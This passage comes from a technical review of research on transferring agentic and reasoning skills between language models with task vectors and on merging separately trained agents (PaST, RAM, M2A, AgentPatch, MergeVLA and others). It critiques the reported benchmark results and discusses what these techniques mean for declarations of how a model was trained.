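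The team added v at full strength to the official instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. They tested the resulting models on arithmetic (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval and the stricter HumanEval+), science questions (SciQ) and difficult logic tasks (BigBenchHard). Scores are percentages of correct answers, and "prompt" means an added instruction to think step by step.

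| Test | 1.5B | 1.5B + vector | 1.5B + vector + prompt | 7B | 7B + vector | 7B + vector + prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 47.7 | 50.0 | 55.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| HumanEval | 54.9 | 57.1 | 59.2 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| HumanEval+ | 51.2 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 71.3 | 74.5 | 75.0 |
| SciQ | 25.6 | 27.1 | 27.2 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| BigBenchHard | 6.7 | 16.9 | 19.0 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 28.7 |

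On GSM8K, the vector alone added 2.6 points to the smaller model and 3.6 to the larger. The main reported gains of about five points include the prompt, and the paper gives no score for the unmodified models with that prompt. Subtracting the vector from the smaller model cut its GSM8K score to 33.4%. This fits the idea that the vector holds something useful for reasoning, but subtracting a random vector of the same size could also have damaged the model, and the paper doesn't report that comparison.

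The low baseline is a bigger problem. Morris and colleagues used two GSM8K baselines for the unmodified 7-billion-weight model, and both were more than 15 points above the 60.3% that the model reached here even with the vector and the prompt. This gap suggests that the prompt format or the method of extracting the final answer lowered the model's score here by many points. The vector may have helped partly by making the format of the answers more consistent, a change that Zbeeb and colleagues noticed. They ran each test only once. The results therefore suggest a modest transfer, some of which may be in answer style.

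### Moving tool use between domains

Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, study the transfer of something much closer to agentic skill. In their method, Parametric Skill Transfer (PaST), they assume that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model facts about a new domain with little compute, but that the model learns to use those facts through reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute. They therefore run reinforcement learning once, in a source domain, and reuse the result in other domains.

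The team first fine-tunes the base model on documents from the source domain, which gives θ_SFT. Reinforcement learning continues from there and gives θ_RL. The skill vector is the difference between the two:

v = θ_RL − θ_SFT.

They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on documents from the target domain, which gives θ′_SFT, and add the vector:

θ_final = θ′_SFT + v.

The reinforcement learning started from θ_SFT, so v contains exactly the weight changes that training made. The calculation is an analogy of the kind Ilharco and colleagues used: the source model before reinforcement learning is to the source model after it as the target model is to the model the team wants.

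The tool-use test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and ToolBench, a collection of more than 16,000 APIs, which are interfaces that let a program use an online service. The model received only the APIs' names and had to rely on its training for what each one did and which inputs it needed. The source domain was the Movies category, which has 111 APIs. Supervised training taught the model the documentation for these APIs and a format in which it writes a thought, names an action and supplies the inputs.

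In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model had up to five turns to complete a request, and GPT-4o-mini simulated the replies of the real services. The model gained 0.1 points for a valid call that succeeded, lost 0.1 for a well-formed call that failed, and lost 0.2 for a badly formatted call or an invented API. It gained 0.2 for ending the task itself and lost 0.5 for running out of turns. It also gained a full point if GPT-4.1 judged the request solved, or half a point if partially solved. This was fully agentic reinforcement learning because the rewards cover several steps and depend on how the environment responds.

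The team then added the Movies vector to models for 20 other categories, such as weather, finance and email. These models had been trained on their own categories' documentation and the format for acting, but not with reinforcement learning. Adding the vector raised their mean success rate from 21.9% to 32.2%, with gains in all 20 categories. The rate rose from zero to 16.7% in Advertising and from zero to 11.1% in SMS.

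In one example, a user asks for download links to an Instagram post and a reel, and the service replies that the account is private. Without the vector, the model tries a tool that doesn't exist, then two more invented ones, and finally attributes the failure to the API. With the vector, the model tries the reel as well, gets the same reply, and tells the user that the account is private. The Movies training taught it nothing about Instagram, so what transferred seems to be the ability to respond sensibly to an error.

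### Why the vector goes in last

Tang and colleagues also tested PaST on LooGLE, a set of questions about long documents. The model studied each document during training and then had to answer without seeing it. On ten documents, they compared different ways of combining the skill with the new knowledge:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune on the documents, no skill vector | 32.9 |
| Fine-tune the reinforcement-learned model on the documents | 30.3 |
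| Add the vector, then fine-tune on the documents | 36.5 |
| Fine-tune on the documents, then add the vector | 44.6 |

Fine-tuning the model after reinforcement learning gave worse results than skipping reinforcement learning. The supervised training on new material apparently disrupted the skill, and adding the vector at the end avoided this. This comparison used only ten documents, but in a larger test on 50, adding the vector last also beat plain fine-tuning, by 38.1% to 30.1%.

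Reinforcement learning on the target documents reached 44.0% after 75 steps and 46.2% after 100. Adding the vector delivered about 88% of the improvement from the 100-step run. That run took 91 minutes per document on eight A100 chips, while adding the vector took no training time on the target. The best-performing order also complicates a training declaration, because the target model's training includes only supervised fine-tuning and the skill is added afterwards with the vector.

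### Nearly orthogonal updates

PaST's designers think the vector fits so well because supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the weights in nearly orthogonal directions, meaning at right angles to each other. To measure this, they treat each update as a long list of numbers and calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖).

Here ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖A‖ is the length of A. A cosine of 1 means A and B point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Across three benchmarks and two reinforcement learning methods, the average cosine between the supervised and reinforcement updates was about −0.002.

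Tang and colleagues also give a reason why this should prevent interference. For a layer input x, the updates A and B add xA and xB to the layer's output. If the inputs are centred on zero with the same variance σ² in every direction, the average overlap between these two additions is σ²⟨A, B⟩, which is zero when the updates are orthogonal.

However, long lists of random numbers also tend to be nearly orthogonal. The researchers tried to rule this explanation out by comparing updates of the same type from different domains. The cosine was 0.031 between two supervised updates and 0.026 between two reinforcement updates. Both are more than ten times the magnitude of the −0.002 between a supervised and a reinforcement update, so there does seem to be a real difference between the types. But the difference in angle is small, since two supervised updates are about 88 degrees apart and a supervised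 and a reinforcement update are about 90. Almost any two updates in the study are close to a right angle, and Ilharco and colleagues found the same for supervised training on different image tasks.

Orthogonal updates can still interfere. In the two-weight model, the updates (1, 0) and (0, 1) are exactly orthogonal. Applied separately to the base (2, 3), they add 3x and 2x to its output. Applied together, they give (3, 4), which outputs 12x, an increase of 6x instead of 5x. Layers in a real network also build on one another, so a result about one layer isn't enough to predict how the whole model will behave. The scores after adding the vector are better evidence that the skill and the knowledge can coexist.

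### How far the tool-use result goes

The Movies experiment shows that adding weight differences can move part of what agentic reinforcement learning teaches from one model to another. It doesn't show that this can turn a model with no agentic training into an agent, because the target models had already learned the tools' documentation and had learned a format for acting by imitating the opening steps of example runs. A declaration that covered supervised training on tool use would record this. The models' shared starting point was also instruction-tuned, so it may already have had some of the skill, as with the adapters discussed under "Can agentic skill be trained into a small adapter?".

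Success also stayed low, with the models failing on about two-thirds of the requests even with the vector. Half of the target categories had seven test requests or fewer, and SMS had only three. Each score averages three runs, so the 11.1% for SMS is one success in nine attempts. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single category's result, because all 20 categories moved in the same direction.

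The environment was fairly easy. A language model that imitates a service may tolerate more mistakes or behave more predictably than the real one, and five turns are few compared with the dozens of steps some agents take. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they worked mainly with 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 models and that other sizes and designs need testing. They always added the vector at full strength, so a different λ might have improved the results.

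### From one version of a model to the next

In PaST, the source and target models start from identical weights. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested transfer between two versions of a base model. They added the weight difference between Meta's instruction-tuned and pre-trained Llama 3.0 8B to the pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B. This raised the pre-trained Llama 3.1's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 36.4% to 83.3%, slightly above the 80.5% of Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3.1. On GSM8K, the score rose from 56.6% to 79.8%, against 86.5% for Meta's version. The reverse transfer, from 3.1 to 3.0, worked about as well.

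A transferred vector can be older than the model that receives it. Meta had finished fine-tuning Llama 3.0 before it released Llama 3.1, and a record of Llama 3.1's pre-training would not include that fine-tuning.

To find out when transfer fails, Lin and colleagues used five snapshots from the training of OLMo 2 7B, an open model. Three came from the first stage of training, on general web text, and two from a second stage that added more science and mathematics. They fine-tuned each snapshot on the same mathematics data and added the resulting vectors to the other snapshots. The final snapshot scored 65.5% on GSM8K without fine-tuning and 75.5% after its own fine-tuning. Adding the vector from the snapshot just before it to the untuned final snapshot raised the score to 77.1%, while adding the vector from the earliest snapshot lowered it to 19.6%.

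All five snapshots come from one training run, so a common ancestor isn't enough. The models must also be close enough for the vector to have the same effect in both. The damage wasn't permanent, since the model that had fallen to 19.6% reached 78.6% after some fine-tuning of its own.

The direction of transfer also mattered. The vector from the last snapshot of the first stage raised the next snapshot from 64.5% to 68.6%, while the reverse transfer lowered the earlier one from 24.4% to 22.6%. Lin and colleagues conclude that stronger models make better use of transferred fine-tuning. Another possible explanation is that a vector contains only what its source still had to learn. The later snapshot could already solve most of the problems, so its vector may have lacked what the weaker model needed. If so, a vector from a base model that was already a fair agent would do less for a base model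 that had never learned to act.

### Aligning models before adding

Undoing the weight differences that don't affect behaviour may make models compatible even after their weights have diverged. In the two-weight example, dividing the first weight of the model (6, 1) by three and multiplying the second by three gives (2, 3). The model still outputs 6x, but adding (0, 1) now gives the correct 8x.

Rinaldi and colleagues move task vectors between large models by reordering units. Reordering is harder in attention layers, which contain several "heads" that work in parallel, because mixing units from different heads changes what the model computes. Their method, TransFusion, first pairs whole heads from the two models, using a measure that doesn't depend on the order of the units, and then reorders the units within each pair. It applies the same reordering to the task vector before adding it to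 the new model. The method needs no training or data. They report that vectors moved this way improved newly released versions of pre-trained models on the vectors' tasks.

Horoi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs*, also rotate and rescale parts of the attention layers to align the models. They moved the reasoning skill that Nvidia had trained into Nemotron-Nano, a descendant of Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1, to Tulu3, which the research institute AI2 had developed separately from the same pre-trained Llama 3.1. Tulu3 originally averaged 29.3% across six sets of mathematics and science problems. Adding the weight differences without alignment raised this to 63.3%, and adding them after alignment raised it to between 63.8% and 64.4%, depending on the alignment method. Nemotron-Nano itself scored 69.7%.

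Plain addition gave Tulu3 about 84% of Nemotron-Nano's advantage, a far larger effect than in *Reasoning Vectors*, and alignment added about a point. The models share an ancestor, so there may have been little to align. Alignment should matter more for models with separate origins, but this experiment doesn't test that. Zbeeb and colleagues consider moving a vector from a Llama model to a Qwen model an open question.

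## How are separately trained agents merged, and what is lost?

Moving a single skill means adding one task vector. A developer who wants one model to write code, call tools and operate a phone has to combine several vectors, which change many of the same weights. Researchers have merged agents with little loss on short tasks, such as writing the right tool calls. Skills that depend on long interaction with an environment have suffered more, and some merged models stopped working altogether.

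### Averaging, TIES and DARE

The simplest method is to average the experts' weights. For N experts with the same base, this is equivalent to adding the sum of their task vectors to the base with the strength λ set to 1/N. Averaging keeps shared changes from overshooting. If three experts each learned to raise the same weight by 0.03, adding all three changes in full would raise it by 0.09, whereas averaging raises it by 0.03, as each expert did.

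Averaging does nothing about disagreement. Suppose three experts change a weight by +0.06, −0.03 and +0.002. The average is about +0.011, which is far from what either of the first two learned, and the third change may be no more than noise. TIES, a method from 2023, deals with such conflicts in three steps:

1. For each expert, keep only the largest changes, such as the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
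2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the changes with that sign, ignoring the zeros.

In the example, the first step removes +0.002. The other two changes add up to +0.03, which is positive, so the merge keeps only the positive change, +0.06. This is exactly what the first expert learned at this weight, and the second expert's negative change is discarded. The method works only if an expert can lose some of its changes without much harm.

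DARE, from 2024, relies more heavily on the same assumption. It drops a random share p of each expert's changes and divides the rest by 1 − p. With p at 0.9, a thousand changes of 0.001 become about a hundred changes of 0.01, so their total stays about the same. If two experts changed the same weight, the chance that both changes remain is only 1%, so the experts conflict far less often. The developer applies DARE to each task vector, then merges the results by adding them together or using TIES.

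### Signal dilution

These methods grew out of supervised fine-tuning, which tends to change most of a model's weights. In *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue that they suit reinforcement learning less well. They examined three public agents that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, counting any weight that differed by more than 0.00001 as changed. Training had changed 3.2% of the weights in CURE (coding), 46.2% in ToolRL (tool use) and 54.3% in MemAgent (answering questions about very long texts).

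The agents also differed in how much their changes overlapped. Of the weights that training changed in the tool agent, 40.8% were unchanged in the other two agents. The figure was 47.5% for the memory agent but only 6.3% for the coding agent.

Averaging weakens these unique changes for no benefit. If only the tool agent changes a weight, raising it by 0.03, the average change across the three agents is (0.03 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.01. Two-thirds of what the agent learned at that weight is lost, even though no other agent's change conflicted with it. Yuan and colleagues call this signal dilution. To test whether it matters, they added only one agent's unique changes to the base model. This clearly improved the model in that agent's field and did almost no harm in the other two. When they cut the same changes to a third of their size, most of the benefit disappeared.

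A developer could avoid dilution by setting λ to 1, but the changes that several agents share would then add up to too large an update. No single λ suits both the weights that only one agent changed and those that several agents changed.

TIES leaves zeros out of the average, but this doesn't solve the problem because it keeps the same share of changes from every expert. If it keeps the top 20%, it discards more than 60% of the memory agent's changes. The coding agent made meaningful changes to only 3.2% of the weights, so TIES would keep mostly noise from it and average that noise in with what the other agents learned. DARE drops changes at random, which is risky if an agent has only a few and needs them all.

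### Reinforced Agent Merging

Yuan and colleagues' own method, Reinforced Agent Merging (RAM), treats each weight according to how many agents changed it:

- If no agent changed the weight, RAM leaves it at the base model's value.
- If one agent changed it, RAM keeps that change in full.
- If two or more agents changed it, RAM averages their changes and ignores the agents that left it alone.

So if only one agent changes a weight by 0.03, the change stays at 0.03. If the tool agent changes a weight by 0.02 and the memory agent changes it by 0.04, RAM divides the sum by two instead of three, which gives a merged change of 0.03.

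The averaged weights still lose something, so a second version, RAM+, strengthens each agent's unique changes to make up for it. Let C_shared be the part of an agent's improvement that comes from weights it shares with other agents, and C_unique the part that comes from its unique weights. Suppose averaging removes a fraction r of the shared part. (This r has nothing to do with an adapter's rank.) To restore the original total, RAM+ has to multiply the unique part by a factor f such that

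(1 − r)C_shared + f·C_unique = C_shared + C_unique,

which gives f = 1 + r(C_shared/C_unique). Nobody knows how much each weight contributes, so the method assumes that they contribute equally on average. It can then replace C_shared/C_unique with the overlap ratio ρ, which is the number of shared changes divided by the number of unique ones. It also caps ρ at 2 to keep the factor from becoming too large:

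f = 1 + r·min(ρ, 2).

An agent with 60 shared changes and 40 unique ones has an overlap ratio of 1.5, so with r = 0.1 its factor is 1 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.15. If each change contributes one unit, averaging cuts the shared part from 60 to 54 and rescaling raises the unique part from 40 to 46, which brings the total back to 100. The tool agent has a similar ratio, about 1.45. The coding agent's ratio is about 15, which would give a factor of 2.5, but the cap limits it to 1.2.

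### What the merged agents could do

Yuan and colleagues compared the methods on 12 scores, four in each of three fields. The first three columns below give the average for each field, and the last gives the average of all 12 scores. "Task arithmetic" is the plain sum of task vectors with a tuned λ.

| Model | Coding | Tool use | Memory | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.3 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 48.70 |
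| Memory agent, the best single agent | 40.8 | 53.6 | 78.9 | 57.77 |
| Task arithmetic | 42.1 | 61.6 | 71.1 | 58.28 |
| TIES | 41.5 | 62.4 | 76.2 | 60.02 |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 41.2 | 73.6 | 75.2 | 63.33 |
| RAM | 41.9 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 64.82 |
| RAM+ | 42.8 | 77.1 | 79.7 | 66.55 |

The best single agent is a fairly weak baseline, because eight of the tests are outside its field. Using each agent only for its own field would give an average of 64.43. RAM scores just above this and RAM+ about two points above, so one merged model did at least as well on average as three separate ones on these tests.

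Dilution may well be real, but it doesn't fully explain which methods do well. In the field averages, task arithmetic lost 12 points on tool use and almost 8 on memory compared with the specialists, but it lost nothing on coding, where the specialist averaged 40.7. That fits the dilution argument, because the coding agent had few unique changes to dilute. But DARE was the strongest of the older methods, even though Yuan and colleagues expected its random dropping to damage sparse agents.

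Some of the gains also rest on very few test items. Scores on two of the tool-use tests differ by steps that imply only 16 and 24 items. On the 24-item test, RAM+ scored 70.83% and the tool agent 58.33%, a difference of three items, and an appendix lists RAM+ one item lower. The researchers also compared several values of r using these 12 scores. The main result uses the value that scored best, 0.1, which may slightly inflate RAM+'s scores.

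Results on broader tests in the same paper are more modest. The coding agent averaged 50.92% on a larger set of coding scores, compared with 49.64% for the best merged model. The specialist and the best merged model scored 77.74% and 77.51% on 13 tool-use tests, and 78.36% and 77.57% on texts of up to 896,000 tokens. RAM therefore seems to preserve nearly all of each agent's skill, but probably doesn't improve on the specialists.

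A merge that only preserves existing skills still matters for a training declaration. The coding agent averaged 52.3% on the four tool-use tests, slightly below the base model. After Yuan and colleagues merged it with the tool agent using RAM+, the average was 77.4%, and the coding scores didn't fall. The coding agent's own training record wouldn't explain this gain. RAM also takes very little computing, and merging the three agents took 75 seconds.

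However, the tests don't show whether a merged model can act over many steps. The tool-use tests compare the model's function calls with the correct ones, but don't run a long task in which early mistakes affect later steps. The memory tests score a final answer about a long text. A model could do well on both and still fail to recover when a tool returns an error.

RAM may also become less effective as the number of agents grows, because fewer changes remain unique. When Yuan and colleagues added a search agent and another tool-using agent to the comparison, the share of the memory agent's changes that were unique fell from 47.5% to 21.9%. They tested merging only on models with 3 and 7 billion weights. For three agents built on the 3-billion-weight Llama model, TIES and DARE lowered instruction-following accuracy by more than 10 points under the more lenient scoring, while RAM lowered it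 by 2.5.

### Merging a reasoning model into an agent

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *M2A*, tested merging on much longer tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 30,000 records of coding agents at work, using supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. They then merged this agent with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length about mathematics but has no comparable training as an agent. They hoped the merge would make the agent think more carefully.

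The main test was SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which the agent must explore a code base, edit files and submit a fix. The table also gives scores on GAIA, a test for general assistants. SLERP averages two sets of weights along an arc instead of a straight line.

| Model | SWE-Bench solved (%) | Reasoning tokens per step | Steps per problem | GAIA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
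| Agent before merging | 44.0 | 253 | 175 | 73.3 |
| Reasoning model | 0.2 | 1,801 | 9 | not reported |
| Task arithmetic | 47.6 | 837 | 87 | 66.1 |
| SLERP | 47.2 | 747 | 88 | 26.7 |
| TIES | 39.0 | 495 | 112 | 66.7 |
| DARE | 22.0 | 1,219 | 69 | 40.6 |
| M2A | 51.2 | 327 | 178 | 78.8 |

Task arithmetic more than tripled the reasoning at each step and halved the number of steps, so the merged agent reasoned more but checked the code less often. It still solved slightly more software problems than before, so disrupting an agent's routine doesn't always worsen its results. On GAIA, though, all four older methods lowered the score. Wang and colleagues also chose each method's strength by its results on SWE-Bench Verified, so the software scores show these methods at their best.

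The merged models collapsed soon after the strength λ passed that best value. Their reasoning length, which had stayed close to the original agent's, jumped almost to the maximum response length, and they no longer acted effectively. Setting λ slightly too high could therefore turn a working agent into one that hardly acts.

Wang and colleagues' own method, also called M2A, tries to protect the moments when the agent switches between thinking and acting. They recorded the signals inside the model near the markers that open and close its reasoning and its tool calls, using 100 steps from earlier tasks. If the columns of a matrix Q are unit vectors at right angles that span these signals in one layer, M2A changes the reasoning model's update ΔW to

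ΔW′ = ΔW(I − QQᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. For any recorded signal h, QQᵀh equals h, so ΔW′h is zero.

For example, suppose the reasoning update adds 3x₁ + 2x₂ to a unit's output, where x₁ and x₂ are its inputs. If x₂ is always zero when the agent switches from thinking to acting, M2A removes the 3x₁ and keeps the 2x₂. The update then has no effect on the unit during the switch but can still affect it when x₂ is not zero. This protection is exact only for the recorded signals, and changes to earlier layers of the merged model can alter the signals that reach later ones.

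M2A also scales the reasoning update in each layer to match the size of the agent's own update, and skips layers where the two updates point in less similar directions. The merged agent solved 51.2% of the software problems in about as many steps as the original. It also behaved more carefully, searching 25 times before its first edit instead of 20 and making 17 edits per problem instead of 20. Most of the improvement disappeared without the protection for switching.

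The same experiment is relevant to declarations if we start from the reasoning model. The order of addition doesn't matter in task arithmetic, so the merge also adds an agent's task vector to a reasoning model whose own training is scaled by λ. The merged model solved nearly half of the software problems, while the reasoning model alone solved almost none.

### Skills that fade unevenly

When agents are merged, the average score can hide a large loss in one skill. Shao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPatch*, merged three agents trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images and text. One agent searches for information, one operates phones and computers through their screens, and one examines images by zooming in and cropping. Each figure below is the average of two tests.

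| Model | Search | Screen control | Image inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent in its own field | 49.9 | 49.9 | 77.1 |
| Averaging | 42.4 | 32.9 | 72.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 42.1 | 29.5 | 72.7 |
| TIES | 3.7 | 31.9 | 31.6 |
| TSVM | 47.0 | 38.5 | 78.0 |
| AgentPatch | 49.6 | 41.3 | 79.0 |

Averaging kept 94% of the image agent's score and 85% of the search agent's, but only 66% of the screen agent's. TIES lost nearly all of the search agent's ability, scoring zero on one of the two search tests. TSVM, which reduces the overlap between the strongest directions in the experts' task vectors, was the best existing method but still lost more than 11 points on screen control.

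A merged model can keep most of an agent's skill at controlling a screen and still fail a task, because one wrong action can ruin an otherwise correct attempt. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, the original agent and the merged model both find the right file on a phone. The original agent presses and holds the file, as the task requires, but the merged model taps it, opens an "Open with" menu and gets stuck in a loop. In another example, a merged model creates a note and types the correct text but stops without saving.

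AgentPatch repairs the weakest skill after merging. It starts from the TSVM model, finds the weights that only the screen agent had changed, as RAM does, and moves them 15% of the way towards the screen agent's values. Next, it compares the merged model's failed attempts with the screen agent's successful ones to find the actions that determined success. It identifies the feed-forward units that are most active during those actions, excludes any that also matter for behaviour the model already gets right, and moves the remaining units 2% of the way towards the screen agent's values.

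The repair raised the screen-control score from 38.5% to 41.3%, recovering a quarter of what the merge had lost, without reducing the other two scores. It recovered 4.4 of the 12 points lost on AndroidWorld, which tests phone tasks, but only 1.3 of the nearly 11 lost on OSWorld, which tests desktop tasks.

It is also unclear how much the choice of units matters. When Shao and colleagues moved randomly chosen units instead, the screen-control score fell to 35.7%, about four points below the score before this step. They take this as evidence that their choice matters. But a 2% change to random units should do very little, so the drop may also mean that these scores can vary by several points by chance.

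The method involves no training in the usual sense, because it never uses a loss to adjust the weights. It does require running the agents on practice tasks, analysing the results and editing the model to change its behaviour. A declaration that covers only training would omit all of this work.

### Total failure in robot control

Merging failed most completely in robotics. In *MergeVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements for a robot arm. They trained separate experts on different kinds of task from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and merged them with standard methods. Every merged model had a success rate of zero.

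Fu and colleagues trace this to two causes. The first is in the adapters that fine-tune the vision-language part. For each expert, they marked a weight as useful if the expert's own change to it was large compared with the gap between that change and the merged one. With four experts, about three-quarters of the weights were marked as useful for exactly one expert.

This finding seems to conflict with RAM's, where weights that only one agent had changed were the easiest to merge, but the two studies measure different things. In RAM, a weight is unique if the other agents left it alone, while Fu and colleagues count a weight as useful to one expert even if others changed it too. The training also differed, since the robot experts learned from demonstrations and RAM's agents learned by reinforcement learning. A change that affects only one task vector can still disturb another skill, and RAM's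 tests on tool calls and text don't rule this out for robot movements.

The second cause lies in the part of the model that turns its internal signals into movements. Each expert had trained this part from scratch, so the experts had no common starting point from which to compute meaningful task vectors. Their early layers remained fairly similar, but their final layers had drifted far apart. Even with the first problem dealt with, averaging this part gave zero success.

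Fu and colleagues then removed the self-attention layers from the part of the model that controls movement, since these seemed to spread task-specific changes from layer to layer. They could then average most of that part, but the final layer still couldn't be merged, so they kept a separate copy for each task. The system also has a mask for each task, which switches off unhelpful merged changes, and a router that uses the first camera image to choose the mask and final layer. It succeeded on 90.2% of LIBERO tasks and in 90% of trials with a real robot arm. But this is only a partial merge, because the system still stores separate parts for each task and selects between them while it runs.

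### When multi-step behaviour survives

Merging causes much less trouble when the models have learned to act in the same way. In *Agentic-OPD*, Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026) merged checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in a single training run. The run used reinforcement learning to teach a 3-billion-weight model to answer questions with a search tool, in up to four turns. The best single checkpoint scored 42.1% on one question set and 34.8% on another. All five merging methods, even TIES, did slightly better, scoring between 42.5% and 43.7% on the first set and between 35.1% and 36.2% on the second.

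These checkpoints shared a base model, training data, tools and a format for taking actions. Sharing a base model doesn't seem to be enough on its own. Shao and colleagues' three agents also shared one, but merging them with TIES still ruined two of their skills. Those agents used different tools and saw different kinds of input. Wang and colleagues' reasoning model differed even more from an agent, because it had learned to finish thinking before giving a single answer.

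The choice of merging method has a less consistent effect. DARE was the best older method for Yuan and colleagues' three agents but the worst on software problems for Wang and colleagues. The best methods in each study treated some weights differently from others, either based on which agents had changed them or to protect the signals that control when the model acts. A developer using such a method needs to know which behaviour to protect and usually needs the original agent for comparison.

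High scores on short tests are weak evidence that a merged model can finish long tasks, because small errors build up over many steps. A poor result also doesn't prove that a skill is gone, since AgentPatch recovered some lost ability with only slight changes to the weights.

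## Does separate training match joint training?

A developer who wants one model with several skills can merge separately trained experts or use joint training, which covers all the tasks in a single run. Two controlled comparisons found that joint training had no large advantage in performance. Such an advantage would give developers a strong reason to keep agentic training inside one run, where a declaration could record it. On a test of tool calling, the best merged models scored within two points of jointly trained ones, and scored higher in two of three cases. But joint training needed less compute.

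### Five experts and three ways to combine them

In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University and Tencent used GRPO to train five experts from each of two instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, which had 4 billion and 8 billion weights. The five experts covered mathematics, science, coding, following instructions and agentic tool use. The agent expert learned from 10,229 workplace tasks. The researchers trained every expert twice, once by changing all the weights and once with a rank-32 LoRA adapter.

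They then combined the five skills in three ways. For merging, they added the five task vectors to the base model with λ = 0.6. For joint training, they ran GRPO once on a mixture of the five datasets, in which 12% of the examples were agentic tasks. For distillation, they trained a fresh copy of the base model to match the outputs of the five fully trained experts.

The table gives their scores on version 3 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL v3), which tests whether a model calls the right software functions with the right inputs. Each score is an average over 32 attempts.

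| Model | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.9 | 58.6 |
| Agent expert, full training | 72.2 | 64.9 |
| Agent expert, LoRA | 72.3 | 63.5 |
| Five full experts, merged | 71.8 | 63.5 |
| Five LoRA experts, merged | 68.6 | 63.8 |
| Joint training | 71.3 | 65.6 |
| Distillation from the full experts | 72.4 | 62.2 |

On the 4B model, merging the full experts kept 95% of the agent expert's gain over the base model, and joint training kept 89%. On the 8B model, joint training did slightly better than the agent expert, while merging kept 78% of the gain and distillation 57%. Since no method did best on both models, gaps of a point or two are probably weak evidence that one method is better. Averaging over 32 attempts removes much of the randomness in a model's answers, but not the variation between training runs.

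The LoRA experts nearly matched the full experts on all eight tests in the study, but merging them was less reliable. The merged adapters kept only 56% of the gain in tool use on the 4B model, though they did as well as the LoRA agent expert on the 8B model.

Averaged over all eight tests, merging the full experts, joint training and distillation differed by at most 1.4 points on either model. However, merging and joint training showed a large loss in instruction following. On IFBench, which tests that skill, the 4B expert scored 49.0, the merged model 41.0 and the jointly trained model 39.8. Distillation kept more of the skill, scoring 47.3.

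### Why tool use survived the merge

Wu and colleagues measured the angles between the experts' task vectors in a middle layer of each model. The cosine between the mathematics and science vectors was 0.022 on the 4B model and 0.051 on the 8B model. For every pair that included the agent expert or the instruction-following expert, it was at most 0.0023 in absolute value. All of these angles are close to 90 degrees, as is usual for updates to large models, but those involving the agent expert were even closer than the angle between the mathematics and science vectors.

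This makes it possible to estimate how much of the agent's update remains after merging. The share of it in the merged update is

⟨λ Σᵢ τᵢ, τ_agent⟩ / ‖τ_agent‖² = λ(1 + Σ cos(τᵢ, τ_agent) ‖τᵢ‖ / ‖τ_agent‖),

where the second sum covers the other four experts. If the five updates are about equally long, the four cosines change the 1 in the brackets by less than 0.01. The share is therefore almost exactly λ, or 60%. On the 4B model, 60% of the agent's update was enough for 95% of its gain on BFCL v3.

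Plain averaging sets λ to one fifth, which keeps 20% of the update. The averaged 4B model scored 65.9, achieving 24% of the gain. This fits the criticism that motivated RAM, that plain interpolation dilutes what each agent learned. However, the share of the gain that remains after scaling down an update varies by task. On IFBench, 60% of the instruction-following update delivered only 57% of that expert's gain.

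Nearly orthogonal vectors can still affect the same skill. Training the 4B model to follow instructions lowered its BFCL v3 score by 9.8 points, although the resulting vector was nearly orthogonal to the agent's. The merged model also included 60% of that vector and still scored 71.8.

Raising λ had a side effect on the 8B model, which its developer had trained to answer either with or without a long written chain of reasoning. Wu and colleagues used the model with reasoning switched off, but as they raised λ from 0.3 to 1.0, the share of responses that contained a chain of reasoning anyway rose from almost none to about 66%, and the average response grew from 2,042 tokens to 7,334. Accuracy also rose with λ, but they chose 0.6 so that the added reasoning wouldn't distort the comparison. Merging can therefore unintentionally weaken a behaviour that the developer trained into the base model.

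The researchers also checked whether combining experts let the 4B model solve new problems. With one attempt at each AIME problem, the trained models beat the base model by 4.5 to 6.9 points, but with 32 attempts, none of the three combined models was distinguishable from it. On these mathematics problems, training made correct answers more likely without measurably widening the range of problems the model could solve. Wu and colleagues didn't run the same check on tool use, so their results don't show whether the agent expert could complete tasks that the base model never would.

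### An experiment that began before tool training

The Qwen3 models in that study were already fairly good at calling tools. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) makes a similar comparison but starts from Qwen3-4B-Base, which had only been pre-trained. The researchers first fine-tuned it on 14 million examples, including about 335,000 conversations in which an agent acts. They then trained experts in the same five subjects, using the same 10,229 workplace tasks for the agent. A program rewarded the agent based on the final state of the simulated workplace.

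| Model | BFCL v3 |
|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | 29.73 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 50.05 |
| Agent expert | 59.14 |
| Five experts, averaged | 53.17 |
| Five experts, task arithmetic | 59.25 |
| Five experts, TIES | 61.73 |
| Distillation from the five experts | 61.37 |
| Joint training | 60.74 |

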